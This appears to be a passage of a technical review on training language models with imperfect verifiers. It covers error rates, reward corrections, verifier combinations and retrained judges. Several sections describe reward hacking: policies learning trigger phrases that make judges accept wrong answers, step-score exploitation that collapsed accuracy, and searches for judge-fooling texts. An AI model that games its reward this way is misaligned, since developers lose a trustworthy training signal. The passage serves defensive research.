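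(accepted answers / group size) × (2/β) × log[1 + (policy's probability / reference model's probability)^β]

where β controls how sharply the penalty changes. Two parts of the formula keep the policy from drifting too far. The penalty has little further effect once the policy gives the answer a much lower probability than the reference model does. The first factor also reduces the penalty in groups with few accepted answers. It is 0.25 if the verifier accepts 4 of 16 answers and zero if it accepts none, because pushing the policy away from 16 wrong answers gives no indication of where it should go.

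The table shows the share of CodeContests programming problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once, depending on the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Untrained | GRPO | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

For a user who wants one answer, GRPO is about ten points better than negative-only training, even though 21% of the programs that the tests accepted before training were wrong. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the model scored slightly lower on single attempts after negative-only training than before it. The advantage of negative-only training is that it preserves variety, which helps if a better check can later choose among many attempts. The experiment is weak evidence that negative-only training prevents reward hacking, because GRPO's single-attempt score also rose.

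Learning from rejections also requires a verifier that rejects enough wrong answers. On OlympiadBench, the models checked their own solutions and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Negative-only training improved the 16-attempt score by about two points, and GRPO did slightly better with the larger model.

### Moving the threshold

If a verifier gives each answer a score, the developer can choose the cutoff for acceptance. Raising it reduces false acceptance and increases false rejection, which moves the verifier down and to the left along its ROC curve. On a smooth, concave curve, J is largest where the slope is 1. To the right of that point, a stricter cutoff lowers the false acceptance rate by more percentage points than it raises the false rejection rate. To the left, it raises the false rejection rate by more than it lowers the false acceptance rate, and the only possible benefit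 is higher precision.

How much precision the developer gains depends on the part of the curve near zero false acceptance. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved this for two ways of using a verifier without training. Rejection sampling draws answers until one scores above the cutoff. Best-of-N draws a fixed number and returns the one with the highest score. For a single question, with p as the share of the model's answers that are right, the accuracy of rejection sampling is simply the verifier's precision. As the cutoff rises, or N grows, both methods approach the same limit:

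highest accuracy = s × p / (s × p + 1 − p)

Here s is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. The formula applies when the curve starts at zero. If some right answers score higher than every wrong answer, a high enough cutoff gives perfect accuracy with finite compute.

The following example has two invented verifiers and a policy that is right 20% of the time. With a lenient cutoff, both verifiers accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. They differ only when the cutoff is strict.

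| Verifier and cutoff | Wrong accepted | Right accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Samples per accepted answer | Groups of eight with no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, lenient cutoff | 10% | 90% | 69% | 3.8 | 9% |
| A, strict cutoff | 1% | 9% | 69% | 38 | 81% |
| B, strict cutoff | 1% | 50% | 93% | 9.3 | 40% |

Verifier A's curve is a straight line near the origin, with a slope of 9. A strict cutoff discards nine tenths of the right answers it used to accept, without making the answers it still accepts any more likely to be right. Verifier B's slope is 50, so a strict cutoff raises precision a great deal. But even for B, J falls from 0.8 to 0.49, and the policy gets no training signal from 40% of its groups.

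A test at the lenient cutoff can't distinguish these verifiers. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to any given sampling budget are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. Even if the ROC curve is concave, accuracy may stop improving immediately or reach 100%. Measuring the slope near the origin requires many wrong answers, because a cutoff that accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 produces only about five false acceptances in a sample of 5,000 wrong answers.

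The result also applies to training in an idealised case. Dorner and colleagues show that the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the output of rejection sampling as the penalty shrinks to zero. With the lenient cutoff, the policy's accuracy on this question would therefore rise from 20% to a maximum of 69%.

Rad and colleagues found that a policy can become almost perfect whenever J is positive, which seems to contradict this result, but they assumed random errors. With random errors, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts once will probably be rejected the next time, so right answers earn more on average. In the work on resampling, the verifier always gives the same answer the same score. A wrong answer above the cutoff therefore earns the full reward every time, and replacing it with a right one would not increase the policy's reward.

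### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Another option is to leave the verifier alone and adjust the reward. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections, which assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Their backward correction requires both error rates:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false acceptance rate) / J

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so J is 0.7. An accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.2)/0.7, or 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. Right answers average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, which are the rewards an error-free verifier would give. But dividing by J multiplies the variance of individual rewards by 1/J², which is about 2 here and 100 when J is 0.1.

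The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate:

weight = observed reward − (1 − false rejection rate)

With the same verifier, an accepted answer gets a weight of +0.1 and a rejected one gets −0.9. Right answers average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and wrong answers average 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7. The difference, 0.7, is J, so the average update points in the correct direction but is only 70% as large as with an error-free verifier. The false acceptance rate affects the size of the update, not its direction, which is why the formula leaves it out.

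Both formulas only shift and rescale the observed reward. In basic policy-gradient training, subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average update. If the error rates are the same for every question, the correction therefore changes only the size and randomness of the updates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes it as effectively a change in the learning rate. A useful control would be to train with the uncorrected reward at several learning rates.

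Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier's false rejections depended on format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. Cai and colleagues estimated the false rejection rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based verifier's rejections to a small language model. With natural verifier errors, the two corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the rule-based reward.

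### Why GRPO cancels the correction

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so shifting or rescaling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues instead use the backward formula and change the normalization, dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that a correct verifier's rewards would have. They also test the formula with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing.

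If a quarter of the policy's answers are right, the verifier with a 20% false acceptance rate and a 10% false rejection rate accepts 37.5% of answers. The standard deviation of its rewards is 0.48, compared with 0.43 for a correct verifier. GRPO's average update shrinks to 0.7 × 0.43/0.48, or 63% of the correct size, and the full correction restores that size.

This can affect the final accuracy as well as the speed, because it restores the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Reducing the penalty and raising the learning rate might have much the same effect.

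With Dr. GRPO and the harsh reward model AceMath-7B-RM, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other three combinations of policy and reward model gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. The correction added 1.5 and 0.1 points on programming problems with the lenient reward model RM-Mistral-7B. With GRPO and the adjusted normalization, Qwen3-0.6B gained 2.7 and 2.8 points on grade-school mathematics.

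Another of their results suggests that chance could explain some of these gains. In one comparison, they used the corrected rewards with GRPO but kept the usual division by the standard deviation. By their own argument, this gives exactly the same advantages as no correction, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. Runs that should be equivalent can therefore differ by 3.7 points. The gain of 6.7 points is larger than this, but most of the others are not.

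In a test with planted random errors, the corrected Llama model also reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training with a correct verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. The correction may instead have increased the size of the updates relative to the penalty, which could have helped the run with a correct verifier too.

### Errors that depend on the answer

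Neither correction can protect against a trigger, because both give every accepted answer the same reward. Suppose a verifier accepts all right answers and the 5% of wrong ones that contain a certain word. The backward correction gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected ones −0.05. Wrong answers average a reward of zero, as intended, but those with the word still get 1, the same as right answers. As the word becomes more common in answers, the measured 5% false acceptance rate goes out of date. Updating the rate wouldn't help, because no formula that uses only the verdict can rank a right answer above an accepted wrong one.

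Errors that depend on the question cause a similar failure. Suppose half of the questions have correct references, with J = 1, and half have wrong references that match the policy's usual mistakes, with J = −0.5. The average J is 0.25, so the backward correction multiplies every update by four, including those that make the policy worse. Using a separate J for each question would reverse the harmful updates. But that requires knowing which references are wrong, and a developer who knows that can remove or correct them.

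Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong references, giving it the true error rates. With half of the references wrong, neither this correction nor any of four other modified algorithms beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references. On database queries with natural mistakes in the references, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on corrected data. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy for wrong references other than checking them again. They add that nobody has tested either correction against a false acceptance that the policy can exploit.

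### Combining two verifiers

Many systems use a rule-based verifier first and have a language model recheck its rejections, so an answer passes if either verifier accepts it. If their errors are independent, the combined false rejection rate is the product of their individual rates, while the false acceptance rate rises to at least that of the language model.

At the error rates Cai and colleagues reported on MATH-500, and assuming independent errors, having a language model recheck the rule-based verifier's rejections would lower J from 0.90 to 0.65. False rejection would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but false acceptance would rise from zero to 33.6%. Rechecking would increase J only if the language model accepted less than 8.7% of wrong answers, which is the share of right answers it would recover. If the rules rejected half of all right answers, as they can in general science, the limit would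 be 42%. A recheck is therefore most useful where the rules reject a large share of right answers.

Rechecking increased training time by 25.7% in the hybrid that Huang and colleagues tested with an ordinary small model, and by about 6% with TinyV. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false acceptance rate is unreported, so its effect on J is unknown.

Requiring two verifiers to accept has the opposite effect, reducing false acceptance and increasing false rejection. The size of both changes depends on how strongly the verifiers' errors correlate. If each verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and their errors have correlation r, both accept a wrong answer with probability

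a² + r × a × (1 − a)

The table applies this to two verifiers with the language model's error rates on MATH-500. The correlation of 0.391 is the average Kohli measured among nine judges. The last column assumes a policy that answers correctly 20% of the time.

| Verifiers | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | J | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 38% |
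| Two must accept, independent errors | 11.3% | 29.8% | 0.59 | 61% |
| Two must accept, correlated errors | 20.0% | 24.5% | 0.56 | 49% |

Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer lowers false acceptance and raises false rejection, but correlation between the verifiers shrinks both effects by about 40%. The requirement still helps because these verifiers are lenient. Two harsh verifiers would usually do better if only one had to accept.

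Xu, Li and colleagues also used two language models to label answers and required them to agree. The models' precision was very high, but the hand check covered only answers that both had accepted, so it can't be used to estimate how many correct answers either model rejected.

Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer helps most when a trigger works on only one of them. Suppose the policy learns to put a phrase in every answer that makes verifier A accept it, while verifier B still accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The pair then gives the same verdicts as B alone, and J is 0.8. If one acceptance were enough, the pair would accept every answer and J would be zero. A developer should therefore test both verifiers on the same suspicious answers, such as empty responses, before relying on their agreement.

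A second model can also provide a signal only when a harsh verifier gives the policy none. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, 2026) used a process reward model to supplement the verifier without overriding it. Gupta and Joshi explain that the system uses this model only when the verifier has rejected every answer in a group. When Agrawal used the model's step scores directly as the reward, those scores rose while the verifier's stayed flat. In one such run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. VeriGate avoided this reward hacking, probably because the step scores could never outweigh an acceptance by the verifier.

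### Retraining judges on their own mistakes

If a response is known to trigger false acceptance, the judge can learn to reject it. Zhao and colleagues cut off responses early, labelled the fragments as wrong and trained a judge on them. Its acceptance rate for empty responses and stock openings fell to 0.1%. They tested the judge only on fixed responses, so this doesn't establish that it would stay reliable when a model is trained against it.

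In a stronger test described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers searched for short texts that made a judge accept wrong answers. They then used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, to adjust the judge to reject those texts. Across ten GRPO runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few runs with the original judge had collapsed completely and raised its average. The retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that the researchers had seen on two datasets.

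A new search still found texts that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. Retraining had removed the triggers that this policy used during these runs, but others might emerge with a longer run or a stronger policy. Training a judge mostly on wrong answers could also make it reject more correct ones, so its false rejection rate needs measuring again.

The table compares the main remedies by their results and by the errors they faced.

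| Remedy | Result | Extra cost | Errors it faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | 31.2 instead of 20.4 | Small model rechecks about 10% of rejections | Planted format errors |
| Backward correction | Up to 6.7 points in mathematics with Dr. GRPO, up to 2.8 with GRPO and adjusted normalization | Labels for a fifth of the questions | Natural errors of reward models |
| Rules, then TinyV | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per step | Natural false rejections |
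| Rules, then an ordinary small model | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time | Natural false rejections |
| Step scores when all answers fail | Avoided hacking of the step scores | A process reward model | Step scores that the policy could exploit |
| Retrained judge | Prevented eight collapses | Searching for triggers and retraining | Triggers found by search |

Only seven of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. One alternated the flawed verifier with a correct one, which prevented collapse only when the correct verifier judged every second step. Nobody has shown that a single remedy handles random, exploitable and other systematic errors together.

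### Measuring both rates during training

Choosing among these remedies requires knowing both error rates, measured on the policy's own answers. Overall accuracy is only a rough guide. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than at the start, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

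Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training. One way to do this with little effort is to label a sample of accepted answers and a separate sample of rejected ones, then weight each sample by how often the verifier gives that verdict. The invented example below shows why the weighting matters.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
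| Answers accepted | 30% | 90% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 15% | 15% |
| Rejected answers that are right | 10% | 10% |
| False acceptance rate | 6.7% | 60% |
| False rejection rate | 21.5% | 1.3% |

Labelling shows that the verifier's error rate among accepted answers is the same at both times, and so is its error rate among rejected answers. But at the end, 135 of every 1,000 answers are wrong and accepted, while 90 are wrong and rejected. The verifier was harsh on this policy's answers at the start and is very lenient at the end, and J has fallen from 0.72 to 0.39.

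The number of labels limits what such a test can detect. If a verifier accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its false acceptance rate could still be about 1%. That is enough for a trigger to spread, so a developer also needs to search for triggers. Empty responses and stock phrases are easy to try. Rewording accepted answers can reveal less obvious triggers. When researchers reworded the responses of a policy trained with a process reward model, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

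False rejection is easier to test without human labels, because rejecting an equivalent rewrite of a reference answer is certainly an error. Testing the verifier on such rewrites, like those Xin used, can reveal a faulty setting before training starts. The rewrites can't replace a sample of the policy's answers, because the policy may rarely use the forms the verifier rejects.

Measuring errors for each question can also show what to repair. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang's audit of 16 programs per problem predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those false acceptances.
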